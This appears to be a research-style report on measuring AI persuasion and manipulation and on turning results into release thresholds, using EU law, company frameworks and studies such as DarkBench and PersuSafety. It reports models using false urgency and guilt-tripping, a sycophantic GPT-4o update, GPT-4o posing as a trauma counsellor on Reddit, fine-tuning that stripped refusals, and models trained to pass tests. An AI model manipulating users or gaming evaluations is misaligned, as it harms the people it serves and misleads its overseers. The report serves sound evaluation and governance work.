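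xAI concludes that the model doesn't pose significant risks from advanced persuasion, because it did badly on a particularly simple test. The card gives no score at which xAI would have decided otherwise. The inference is also weak, since tricking a small model into saying a word is very different from changing what voters or savers decide. The newer model outscored the older one on most of the card's tests of biology, chemistry and hacking and still did worse at the game, so success at it may depend on some narrow skill or on how each model happens to play. A high score would be a reason to investigate further. A low one provides little reassurance about people.

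Shanghai AI Laboratory sets two lines for each risk and specifies in advance how developers should respond when a model crosses them. The yellow line is an early warning, and a model that crosses it needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. The red line marks an intolerable risk, at which the developer should suspend development, release or both. In the laboratory's July 2025 assessment, most of the models tested had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation because of how effectively they influenced people, but none had crossed a red line.

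The laboratory measured how far models could persuade people and other models. It later tested how far newly released models could persuade other models. Tests between models are quick to repeat, but models may not respond to persuasion as people do. The laboratory has no power over most of the companies whose models it tests, so its yellow line is a recommendation to them. Google can act on its own alert threshold, but has made fewer promises about what it will do.

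### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits

A company can rewrite or abandon its framework, but Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is binding law and has applied since February 2025. The most serious breaches can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation has several conditions, all of which must hold:

- The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
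- The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- As a result, they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or to others.

Under the Act, a distorting effect is enough even if nobody had that objective, though the word "purposefully" seems to require intent. The Act's explanatory recitals say that a company need not have intended the harm. They also exempt common and legitimate commercial practices that comply with other laws, such as ordinary advertising. A bank could argue that this exemption covers a brisk sales pitch.

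A matched-content experiment could provide evidence on some of these conditions. If 30% of customers buy the expensive fund after the plain message and 36% after the urgent one, then, allowing for sampling error, at least 6% of those who saw the urgent message made a decision they would not otherwise have made. The experiment can't identify those customers, but the article also covers effects on groups. Testing what customers understood could help show whether the message impaired their ability to make an informed choice.

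Whether the harm is significant is harder to settle. Suppose a customer puts €10,000 into the fund that charges 0.9% a year, when the identical fund charges 0.3%. She loses about €60 in the first year, which hardly seems significant, but if the shares grow by 5% a year before fees, she is about €2,700 poorer after 20 years. The Act doesn't specify how large a loss must be to count as significant. In guidelines from February 2025, the European Commission counts financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury, and considers factors such as severity, duration, reversibility and how vulnerable the affected people are. A court could reach different conclusions about a wealthy investor and a pensioner with no other savings.

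Article 5 separately bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. For this ban to apply, the system must also materially distort behaviour and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, but it need not use a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. An average effect over all customers would be poor evidence, so the bank would need results for the people concerned, such as customers in debt.

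### Manipulation in the EU Code of Practice

Article 5 applies to AI systems such as the savings chatbot. The developer of the underlying language model may have separate duties if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, gives such developers a voluntary way to show that they comply.

Harmful manipulation is one of four systemic risks that every signatory to the Code's safety chapter must assess. The Code defines it as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It particularly highlights long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect. The definition might cover a model that could shift the views of millions of voters, but probably not one that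 persuaded a few hundred savers to choose the wrong fund.

For each risk, signatories must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They may release a model only if they find the risk acceptable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess manipulation, a few months after it had removed persuasion from its own framework.

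The Code doesn't say how large an effect on people should define a tier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for company frameworks in August 2025 but left the tier for harmful manipulation undefined. Developers have to choose for themselves which outcome to measure, what baseline to compare it with and how large an effect counts. They report these choices to the EU's AI Office but need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce the risk. A developer could therefore apply a numerical threshold for manipulation to every release without ever publishing the number.

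## Turning a measured effect into a release decision

Suppose the savings trial has found that urgency raised purchases of the more expensive fund by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10 points. To decide whether to launch the assistant, the bank first has to choose a comparison for judging whether 6 points is large or small.

### Five reference points

| Reference point | What a model can do and still pass |
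|---|---|
| The same model in a neutral style | mislead people with false or selective facts, as long as its tone adds little |
| Static text, such as a leaflet | manipulate people about as much as the leaflet does |
| The previous model | become slightly more manipulative with every release |
| A skilled human persuader | match a very good salesperson, with millions of customers at once |
| Expected harm | have a large effect on trivial choices, or any effect if someone underestimates the damage |

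The 6-point effect is the difference between the assistant and a plain-speaking version of itself. A limit on that effect rightly allows the release of an assistant that explains things persuasively but honestly, but the bank also needs separate limits on omissions and falsehoods.

Comparing an assistant with a leaflet can overstate manipulation, because an assistant that answers customers' questions honestly can still sell more than a leaflet. The comparison can also understate manipulation if the leaflet is pushy too. The developer usually writes the leaflet and can shrink the measured effect by making it more persuasive.

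Comparing each model only with its predecessor allows steady drift. If every release may exceed the last by 2 points, the sixth can be 12 points above the starting model without breaking the rule. Drift is even easier if "no significant difference" counts as a pass. With 421 people per model, a trial would miss a rise from 50% to 55% about 70% of the time, and two trials in a row would both miss such a rise nearly half the time. Google DeepMind reports that Gemini 3 Pro's increase in manipulative cues appeared even in conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide. If the effect of these cues rose slowly, comparing each model only with the previous one would be a poor way to catch it. A developer can prevent the drift by keeping one early model and comparing every release with it.

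The same problem can spread across an industry. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a guide from a Washington think tank, recommends asking what risk a model adds beyond that of the tools people already have. But each released model becomes one of those tools, so the next model is compared with a more dangerous baseline.

### AI against human persuaders

A human baseline doesn't drift in this way, but some models have probably passed it already. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people online. Of these, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue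 for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had argued for.

| | Claude | Paid humans |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the persuader towards the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Followed the persuader towards the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
| Quiz score when the persuader argued for right answers | 82.4% | 78.0% |
| Quiz score when the persuader argued for wrong answers | 55.1% | 62.4% |

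People who worked alone scored 70.2%. Overall, quiz takers followed Claude 67.5% of the time and humans 59.9%, a lead of 7.6 points with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 10.6. The lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, apparently because people trusted Claude less after noticing an error. A shorter quiz would have produced a larger lead. In a second experiment, people followed another model, DeepSeek v3, about as often as they followed the humans in the first. DeepSeek was more persuasive than the humans only when arguing for wrong answers.

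Quiz questions are unlike most decisions, and the paid humans were not experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* addresses both points with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people. In its first three experiments, participants rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it in text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The experts were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They picked the topics, prepared for about eight paid hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

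| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary crowdworkers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Coaching let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Nobody's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average. In a fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and AI by about 21 pence.

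But the AI wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut its checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Human and AI groups that made more claims persuaded more, though the researchers didn't randomize the number of claims separately from length and speed.

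The two studies had different results on style. Liu and colleagues linked a small part of Claude's lead, about 1.5 points, to words of total certainty such as "completely". In the debater study, AI used fewer such words than people did, and adjusting for them didn't reduce its lead. Comparing AI with people seems mostly to measure how much material a persuader can supply, so it is a poor test of whether the bank's assistant manipulates customers through tone.

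It is also unclear which humans to compare models with. A rule that a model must not out-persuade skilled humans would block several current models if the humans were debaters, but might not if the models had to write at human speed. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies comparing models with human persuaders and found no significant difference, according to *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026). The studies' results varied widely, largely because their contexts differed.

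Even a clear limit based on human persuaders would not account for volume. The typical canvasser in the study had held about 10,000 conversations over a career. A chatbot involved in 100 million decisions matches the volume of 10,000 such careers, so a model no more persuasive than one good canvasser could still do far more damage.

### Expected harm

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, include volume directly. They propose common limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research, but not manipulation. For cyberattacks, they start from

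expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts a year, P the chance that one succeeds and h the harm from each success. They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI.

The bank can adapt this. Its assistant used urgency in 50,000 conversations, and the earlier example put the loss on a €10,000 purchase at about €2,700 over 20 years. Subtracting the people who would have bought anyway gives

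extra harm = 50,000 × (0.36 − 0.30) × €2,700 = €8.1 million

The trial's interval of 2 to 10 points makes this anywhere from €2.7 million to €13.5 million.

Anterola and colleagues also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access and less than 1 for access limited to trusted customers. It can exceed 1 for open weights, because anyone can copy and alter them. For example, a business that downloads the model can put the urgency back after the bank has removed it.

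The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes risk thresholds of this kind in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) as the most direct link to effects on society but hard to implement. Aviation regulators can set an acceptable rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have a long record of accidents, but AI developers have no such record. Even for cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues rely on a worldwide estimate of $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They describe their other inputs as illustrative, and they found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. For manipulation, the hardest input to estimate is probably h. A fund's fee is a known amount, but there is no agreed monetary value for a vote that someone changed because a chatbot made her feel guilty.

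Still, it works well to choose the margin from expected harm and test against it by comparing the model with a neutral style. If the bank decides it can't justify more than €6.75 million of losses, the margin is 2,500 extra purchases in 50,000 conversations, or 5 percentage points. People who dispute the €6.75 million can still see how the bank arrived at its margin.

### Three rules, two answers

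With a margin of 5 points, the bank could apply any of these rules to its result of 6 points, with an interval of 2 to 10:

- **Act on the estimate.** Block the release if the estimate is above 5. Since 6 is above 5, the bank blocks it.
- **Require proof of harm.** Block the release only if the whole interval is above 5. Since the interval starts at 2, the bank releases the assistant.
- **Require proof of safety.** Release only if the whole interval is below 5. Since the interval reaches 10, the bank blocks it.

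The rules that block this assistant can also lead to different decisions. If the estimate had been 4 points, with an interval of 0 to 8, a rule based on the estimate would have allowed release, but a rule requiring proof of safety would have blocked it.

If the bank requires proof of harm to block release, the burden of proof falls on the assistant's critics, and uncertainty favours release. Requiring proof of safety instead shifts that burden to the bank. The table shows the chance that the assistant passes a trial with 1,000 people per group, depending on how much urgency actually raises purchases.

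| True effect | Act on the estimate | Require proof of harm | Require proof of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 97% | over 99% | 49% |
| 5 points | 50% | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 8 points | 8% | 70% | under 1% |

Under a rule that requires proof of harm to block a release, an assistant whose effect is well above the margin would still be released 70% of the time. Requiring proof of safety would block a nearly harmless assistant about half the time, and customers would lose any benefit it might have had. With 10,000 people per group, both error rates fall below 1%.

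Requiring proof of harm gives developers a reason to run small trials, just as accepting "no significant difference" does. With 100 people per group, the estimate would have to exceed about 18 points before the whole interval was above 5. If developers must instead prove safety, they have to run a large enough trial and pay for the extra participants themselves.

Google DeepMind's general policy is close to requiring proof of safety. If it can't rule out that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as if the model had, and it adds a safety margin to account for the limits of its tests.

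Requiring proof of safety before a full launch of the savings assistant seems right, because the bank can afford a larger trial and customers can't easily tell when something is wrong. Acting on the estimate may be enough for a change to how the assistant recommends podcasts.

### Small effects on a large scale

A model with hundreds of millions of users can do a lot of damage with an effect that no ordinary trial would detect. If a style shifts half a percentage point of decisions, and the model takes part in 100 million of them, then

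0.005 × 100,000,000 = 500,000

decisions turn out differently, on balance. Half a point is a tenth of the bank's margin, and detecting it from a baseline of 30% would take roughly 130,000 people per group. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they study mild effects at all: low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to society.

The margin should therefore shrink as use grows. If the bank tolerates 2,500 bad purchases, it can allow an effect of 5 percentage points across 50,000 urgent conversations but only 0.0025 points across 100 million. No experiment could measure an effect that small. At that scale, it makes more sense to limit how often the model uses urgency, which the developer can count in transcripts. Cutting false urgency from 5% of conversations to 0.05% reduces the expected number of bad purchases a hundredfold, provided the remaining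 cases are no more harmful than the ones removed.

The figure of 500,000 depends on real users responding as strongly as participants, which is doubtful. In the debater study, people took part for money, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Linch guesses that AI's broad persuasive ability, including building relationships and shaping public debate, is still between that of a median person and a median professional. He gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects than to the laboratory results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that success in studies has not turned into persuasion in the real world.

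Laboratory results can also understate real effects. Linch compares two tests of GPT-4o on arguments from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView. Raters working for OpenAI placed the model at about the 78th percentile of human replies. When researchers in Zurich secretly ran it on the forum, it reached the 98th percentile at changing people's minds. It posted under invented identities, including a trauma counsellor's, which an ethics board would probably not allow in an ordinary trial. The two figures measure different things, but they are a reason not to assume that real effects are always smaller.

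In any case, the lack of visible effects is weak evidence about the savings assistant. If real customers respond a tenth as strongly as participants, an effect of half a percentage point in the experiment would still change 50,000 out of 100 million real decisions, and nobody would notice.

### Why one number cannot cover every subject

The size of an effect is a poor guide to its seriousness. In this invented example, the style with the largest effect does the least harm.

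| Decision | Effect of the style | Decisions a year | Changed decisions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the recommended film | 5 points | 10 million | 500,000 | a dull evening |
| Buy the more expensive fund | 2 points | 1 million | 20,000 | about €60 each in the first year |
| Stop taking a prescribed medicine | 0.5 points | 200,000 | 1,000 | possible lasting injury |

A 1-point limit for every subject would block the film recommendations and pass the medical advice.

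Whether a harm can be undone matters separately from how severe it is. A customer who buys the fund can sell it, and the bank could offer a cooling-off period and refund the fees, but a person who delays cancer treatment may lose the chance of a cure. In the debater study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later, which suggests that changes of opinion mostly fade. In the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on a new gift about four and a half months later, but the charity kept the original donations. A style that changes someone's mind for an afternoon is fairly harmless unless she does something like sign a contract before the effect fades.

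The share of vulnerable users can also change the release decision. In the earlier example, the assistant's 2-point average effect came entirely from the 5% of customers who were susceptible to urgency. If a bad purchase does three times as much damage to those customers, perhaps because €10,000 is all they have, the assistant does three times as much harm as one that raises everyone's purchase rate by 2 points. The bank should therefore set a separate margin for customers it has reason to worry about, and weight their losses by how much losing the money would hurt them.

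Using a single limit would also ignore differences between baselines. If the limit on the odds ratio for strengthened beliefs were 2 in every domain, Google DeepMind's explicitly steered model would fail in finance and pass in health, partly because the baseline health cards were already so persuasive.

### Matching the response to the result

Blocking and releasing are not the only choices. The bank could adopt a scale like this one before it sees any results.

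| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| The whole interval is below the margin | release, with routine monitoring |
| The interval includes the margin, and customers could recover their losses | delay for a larger trial, or release to a few customers under close monitoring |
| The effect is too large in finance or health but not elsewhere | restrict the assistant in those subjects |
| Urgency or another style causes the excess | retrain the style and test again |
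| The effect stays too large after repeated fixes, and the harm is severe or permanent | refuse to release |

Retraining the assistant's style takes little work compared with the other responses, and customers keep a useful assistant. But it helps only if tone is the problem. If customers buy the expensive fund because the assistant never mentions the cheaper one, a calmer tone may make the omission harder to notice.

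Restricting the model by subject works only if the system recognises the subject. A customer may start by asking how to divide household bills after a divorce and end by asking where to put the settlement. If only the names of funds trigger the filter, she gets the unrestricted assistant just when she may be easiest to pressure. Refusing to discuss money at all also carries a risk, since she may turn to a worse source.

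Monitoring is a safeguard only if the developer can act on the results. The bank can switch off its chatbot, contact the customers and repay them. A developer that publishes a model's weights can do none of this, so it should meet a stricter margin before publication, even if it allows a looser one for its own hosted service. In the meantime, it can gather more evidence by giving limited access to researchers or a small group of customers.

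Delaying release is most useful when the result is uncertain, because a larger trial may show whether the effect exceeds the margin. If the effect is clearly above the margin, delay helps little unless the developer uses the time to fix the assistant.

After any fix, the tester has to run the experiment again with new participants and new messages. An assistant that can no longer create urgency may use guilt instead, and one trained to sound calm may win more trust for bad recommendations. The retest should therefore cover every technique and subject in the original test, including the one that failed. Results from earlier versions can't replace it, because a newer version may be less safe. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, found that newer GPT and Claude models tried to persuade people on harmful topics less often than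 their predecessors, while Gemini tried more often. The study measured attempts to persuade, not their effects.

### Objections to numerical thresholds

Once a developer has a number to meet, it can train the model to meet it, for example by teaching it to stay calm on familiar questions. It could also pass a test of total persuasion by making the model less informative. In the debater study, limiting the AI to short, slow messages cut its effect by 4.2 points, but also lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. A neutral-style comparison is harder to pass this way, because both versions would become shorter. The developer can also keep the test messages from the people who train the model, then check the model's propensity to manipulate after release. If false urgency appears in 0.2% of test conversations but 5% of real ones, the test result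 no longer applies.

Doctors and health campaigners, whose work often involves persuasion, worry that a limit on how far a model can change people's minds would count against one that talks smokers into quitting. In the quiz experiment, the same model raised scores by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered them by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. Such a limit could penalize the helpful effect as well as the harmful one. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, warns that people easily confuse persuasion with manipulation. A threshold can avoid penalizing an honest case for quitting by counting only manipulation effects.

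The quiz also measures how much more often people followed advice when it was right than when it was wrong. This gap was 43 points for Claude and 50 points for human persuaders. Claude was more persuasive overall, but people were worse at telling its good advice from its bad advice, which is a better reason for concern than its overall success rate. Effect sizes can't settle whether to object to a manipulative process that has a good result, such as using guilt to get a smoker to quit, so the developer has to decide that itself.

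Any cut-off also looks arbitrary near the line, since an assistant with an effect of 4.9 points is hardly safer than one with 5.1. But a stated number is open to criticism, whereas a company that promises only to avoid "substantial" manipulation can decide what that means after seeing the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes two numerical criteria from xAI, which would release a system if it answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and if it was dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. Readers can ask why the first limit is not 1 in 50, and can see that a model could meet the second while lying 49% of the time. Graded responses also make the exact cut-off matter less, since a result just above it could lead to a larger trial instead of a cancelled launch.

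Whoever sets the margin may profit from a generous one. In 50,000 conversations, each percentage point that urgency adds to the sales rate brings the bank 500 more sales. If each customer invests €10,000, that is €45,000 a year in fees. Raising the margin from 5 points to 7 would allow a blocked launch under the rule that acts on the estimate, and a manager with sales targets could easily find a plausible argument for 7. Anterola and colleagues also warn of a race to the bottom, in which one company adopts a weaker or less verifiable trigger and its competitors feel pressure to match it.

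They propose a common minimum with a shared way of measuring it, which any company could exceed. Outsiders could compare companies against the minimum right away, but enforcing it would take an oversight body with the power to audit and impose consequences. The bank can do some of this alone by giving the decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on sales, and by pre-registering the margin, the decision rule and the planned responses. It could still choose a margin of 7 points at the outset, but it would have to defend that choice before knowing that its assistant scored 6.

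## Measuring persuasion without the developer's access

Suppose a consumer group doubts the bank's figure of 6 percentage points. It can recruit its own participants and test the assistant once it is on sale, but it can't repeat the bank's trial. The bank had the assistant before launch, wrote its instructions and could have randomized its own customers. The group has to find a substitute for each of these advantages, and each substitute can bias its estimate.

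### What outsiders lack

| Missing access | What the outsider does instead | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| versions not yet released | tests the public version, or an early one that may still change | either direction, and often too late to stop a release |
| the system prompt (a business's standing instructions to the model) | tests the bare model or guesses the instructions | too low if the real prompt pushes sales, too high if it forbids pressure |
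| a version without safeguards | treats refusals as evidence of safety | too low for anyone who can get past the safeguards |
| records of real conversations | writes test prompts | too high if the prompts are provocative, too low if they are bland |
| the power to randomize real customers | recruits paid participants | either direction, because stakes, motives and attention all differ |

An evaluator with early access may still test a version that differs from the one released. The UK's AI Security Institute examined GPT-5.5 before release but could not verify that the safeguards against hacking worked in the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A late edit to a savings assistant's tone would be even easier to miss, since few people would consider it a safety change.

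Outsiders can sometimes remove safeguards. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own examples, to stop GPT-4o from refusing to argue for atrocities. Its refusal rates on five kinds of extreme topic, which had ranged from 9% to 39%, fell to 2% or less. But fine-tuning may change more than the safeguards, so a tester can't be sure that the altered model persuades as the original would have.

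A developer can choose to close some of these gaps. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received from OpenAI the final version, a version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning, which companies usually hide. METR was measuring performance on software tasks, but a persuasion tester would need much the same access. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

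The errors in the table also multiply. Suppose the assistant uses false urgency in 5% of real conversations and this raises purchases in those conversations by 6 percentage points, which makes 3 extra purchases per 1,000 conversations overall. An outsider using provocative prompts might find urgency in 40% of conversations and measure a 3-point effect on paid participants, which implies 12 extra purchases per 1,000. With bland prompts, the same outsider might find urgency in only 1% of conversations, which implies 0.3. The second estimate is a fortieth of the first, and a reader could not see a mistake in either.

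### What a company can learn from its own users

A company that runs a chatbot can randomly assign its users to two versions and track their behaviour for weeks. These users are dealing with their own money and problems, and don't know they are being studied. Detecting an effect of half a percentage point takes about 130,000 people per group. Few outsiders could afford to recruit that many, but a service with hundreds of millions of users could enrol them very quickly.

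The result depends on what the company chooses to measure. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI said its A/B tests had looked good because people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests usually measure approval, return visits and sales, and manipulation can raise all three. To detect manipulation, the bank would have to count purchases that customers regret, such as those they cancel within the cooling-off period or those of the more expensive of two identical funds.

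Companies also have no general duty to publish these experiments. A developer may therefore know how much a warmer or more insistent tone changes its users' behaviour, while outsiders have to estimate it from a few hundred volunteers.

### Counting attempts

An outsider who can't measure efficacy on real users can still measure propensity with automated tests in which one model writes the messages and another judges them.

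For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts designed to provoke six unwanted behaviours, including flattery, posing as a friend to keep users talking, and favouring the developer's own products. They collected one reply per prompt from each of 14 models, all from 2024 or earlier. On average, 48% of replies showed the targeted behaviour, and the rate for individual models ranged from 30% to 61%.

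The 48% average is a poor measure of how often chatbots manipulate people, because the prompts were written to provoke bad behavior. It also combines very different behaviors. The most common, at 79%, was changing the meaning of a text while summarizing or rephrasing it, while sycophancy appeared in only 13% of replies. One of the six categories, willingness to produce harmful material, isn't manipulation of the user, and no category covers false urgency. The benchmark is more useful for comparing models on a single behavior, though Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the private system prompts that shape the products people use.

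Evidence from another test suggests that those prompts matter. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces PersuSafety, a test in which a model tries to persuade a simulated person over up to 15 turns. A judge scores each of 15 unethical tactics as absent (0), unclear (1) or clearly present (2). When GPT-4o had a harmless goal, its average score was 0.24. Adding pressure to the instructions, such as a deadline or a penalty for failure, raised it to 0.29. When the simulated person disliked conflict, the added pressure raised the score from 0.22 to 0.32. These changes are small on a scale of 0 to 2, but they came from instructions that a bank might well give a sales assistant.

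Information about the customer had a larger effect. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a harmless goal and learned of the person's weaknesses, its score for manipulative emotional appeals rose from 1.29 to 1.77 and its score for guilt-tripping from 0.70 to 1.28. A bank's assistant may be able to see a customer's overdraft, so an outsider who tests it with an anonymous account could underestimate how manipulative it is.

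PersuSafety also found that the model that refused the most harmful tasks, again Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used unethical tactics heavily in the tasks it accepted. Liu and colleagues conclude that refusing harmful tasks doesn't predict how a model behaves once it has agreed to one. That warning is useful, but the comparison between models is uneven because the study scores each model's tactics only on the tasks it accepted, so cautious and compliant models are scored on different tasks. Scoring tactics only on tasks every model accepted would be fairer.

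FAR.AI's Attempt to Persuade Eval, which Kowal and colleagues introduced, is a narrower test of whether a model will try to persuade a simulated user of a statement when instructed to. Its 600 statements range from harmless opinions to support for mass murder. In the original tests, GPT-4o attempted persuasion on 59 of 100 extreme topics but refused all 100 direct requests for help with the same acts, so its safeguards evidently covered assistance better than persuasion.

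*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from February 2026, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted to persuade on extreme topics less than 10% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was about 90% when its reasoning-length setting was low and 25% when it was high, while GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero on both settings. Over a year of Gemini Pro releases, the rate rose and fell with no overall trend. Some of those versions are no longer available, so nobody outside Google can repeat the tests on them.

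These results show only whether a model will help a malicious user. Finding out whether a savings assistant would rush its own customers without being told to requires a separate test with ordinary requests. Google DeepMind found that how often a model attempts manipulation does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works, so even an accurate count of attempts does not measure their effect on people.

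### Checking the automated judge

A judge that reads thousands of replies will make mistakes, so researchers compare its labels with human labels on a sample. Kowal and colleagues had three researchers label messages as persuasion attempts or non-attempts, after a practice round in which they agreed on how to treat borderline cases. The sample included roughly equal numbers of each where possible. In a random sample, nearly every message would have been an attempt, so a judge that labeled every message an attempt would have appeared highly accurate.

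The judge agreed with the majority of the three on 84% of messages. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers also report *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa was 0.66, which implies chance agreement of about 53%, since (0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.66. On the extreme topics, where errors matter most, it fell to 0.55. The human raters agreed with each other more closely, at 0.76 on a similar measure, so the judge was probably missing something that people could see. On harmless factual topics the raters barely agreed (0.15), so their ratings don't provide a reliable standard for testing the judge.

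Another check is to change the model that acts as judge. When five models labelled the same GPT-4o conversations on extreme topics, the attempt rate ranged from 56% to 65%. All five results would support the claim that GPT-4o usually tried to persuade, but the range is too wide to show whether it tried more often than a rival at 60%. Judges may also favour models from their own family. In DarkBench, the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' replies as less biased towards Google than the GPT and Claude judges did. In PersuSafety, Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged every model, including itself. A human check put its accuracy at 92.6%, but that single figure doesn't rule out leniency towards some models.

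High accuracy is not enough when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a judge catches 95% of replies with false urgency and wrongly flags 5% of the others, and the assistant uses urgency in 1% of its replies. Out of 10,000 replies:

- with urgency: 95 of 100 flagged
- without urgency: 495 of 9,900 flagged
- total flagged: 590, or 5.9%

Five in six of the flags are false, and the apparent rate is almost six times the true one. A tester who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this:

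true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, the right answer. But the correction depends on an accurate estimate of the false-alarm rate. If the tester estimated that rate from 1,000 replies that people had checked and found to contain no urgency, the 95% interval would run from about 3.6% to 6.4%, and the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 2.5%. For rare behaviour, it is usually better to have people read every flagged reply and a sample of the unflagged ones to estimate how many cases the judge missed.

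Judge models are also poor at grading the strength of persuasion. Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade at different intensities and asked the judge to guess the level. When GPT-4o wrote the messages, the judge was right 86% of the time with two levels to choose from and 2% with 100. It chose some numbers, such as 85, far too often. A judge model like this can count persuasion attempts, but people would have to do the grading to support a claim that one model's urgency is 10% stronger than another's.

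### Simulated users

Automated tests of conversation also need a simulated user. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro play a user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. They tracked 14 behaviours that make software seem human, such as expressing empathy or claiming a childhood. For nine of the 14, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour first showed it in the second turn or later, so a single-prompt test would have missed many cases.

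Longer conversations don't always reveal more attempts to persuade. In the tests by Kowal and colleagues, these attempts were most common early on and declined over ten turns as the conversations moved off the subject. An outsider without transcripts of real conversations has little basis for choosing how long the test conversations should be.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked their method against people more thoroughly than most. Crowdworkers who read a sample of the conversations rated the simulated user as more humanlike than the models it was talking to (4.46 against 3.47 out of 5). Then 1,101 participants chatted for 10 to 20 minutes with a version of Gemini that showed the 14 behaviours either often or rarely. Participants whose version showed them often rated it as more humanlike (4 against 3.25 out of 5) and were somewhat more likely to describe it in words that suit a person.

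So the automated counts track something people notice. But the experiment compared two versions steered towards opposite extremes, so it doesn't show that people would notice ordinary differences between models. It also measured impressions, and an assistant can seem very human without persuading more people to buy the expensive fund.

There is little direct evidence on whether simulated users change their minds as people do. Neither Kowal and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their simulated users' changes of mind with people's. Kowal and colleagues left belief change out of their main measure and noted that other researchers widely dispute whether models reproduce human thinking. Liu and colleagues warned that real conversations could go differently.

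PersuSafety shows how easily a simulation can reproduce what its designers wrote into it. The simulated people had assigned personalities, and every model was least persuasive with the "resilient" one. On a five-point scale, Claude scored 3.27 with the resilient personality and 4.43 with the "emotionally sensitive" one. But the prompt for the resilient personality described someone who resists, so the result mostly shows that the simulator followed its instructions. Claude also assigned these scores, and gave itself the highest average.

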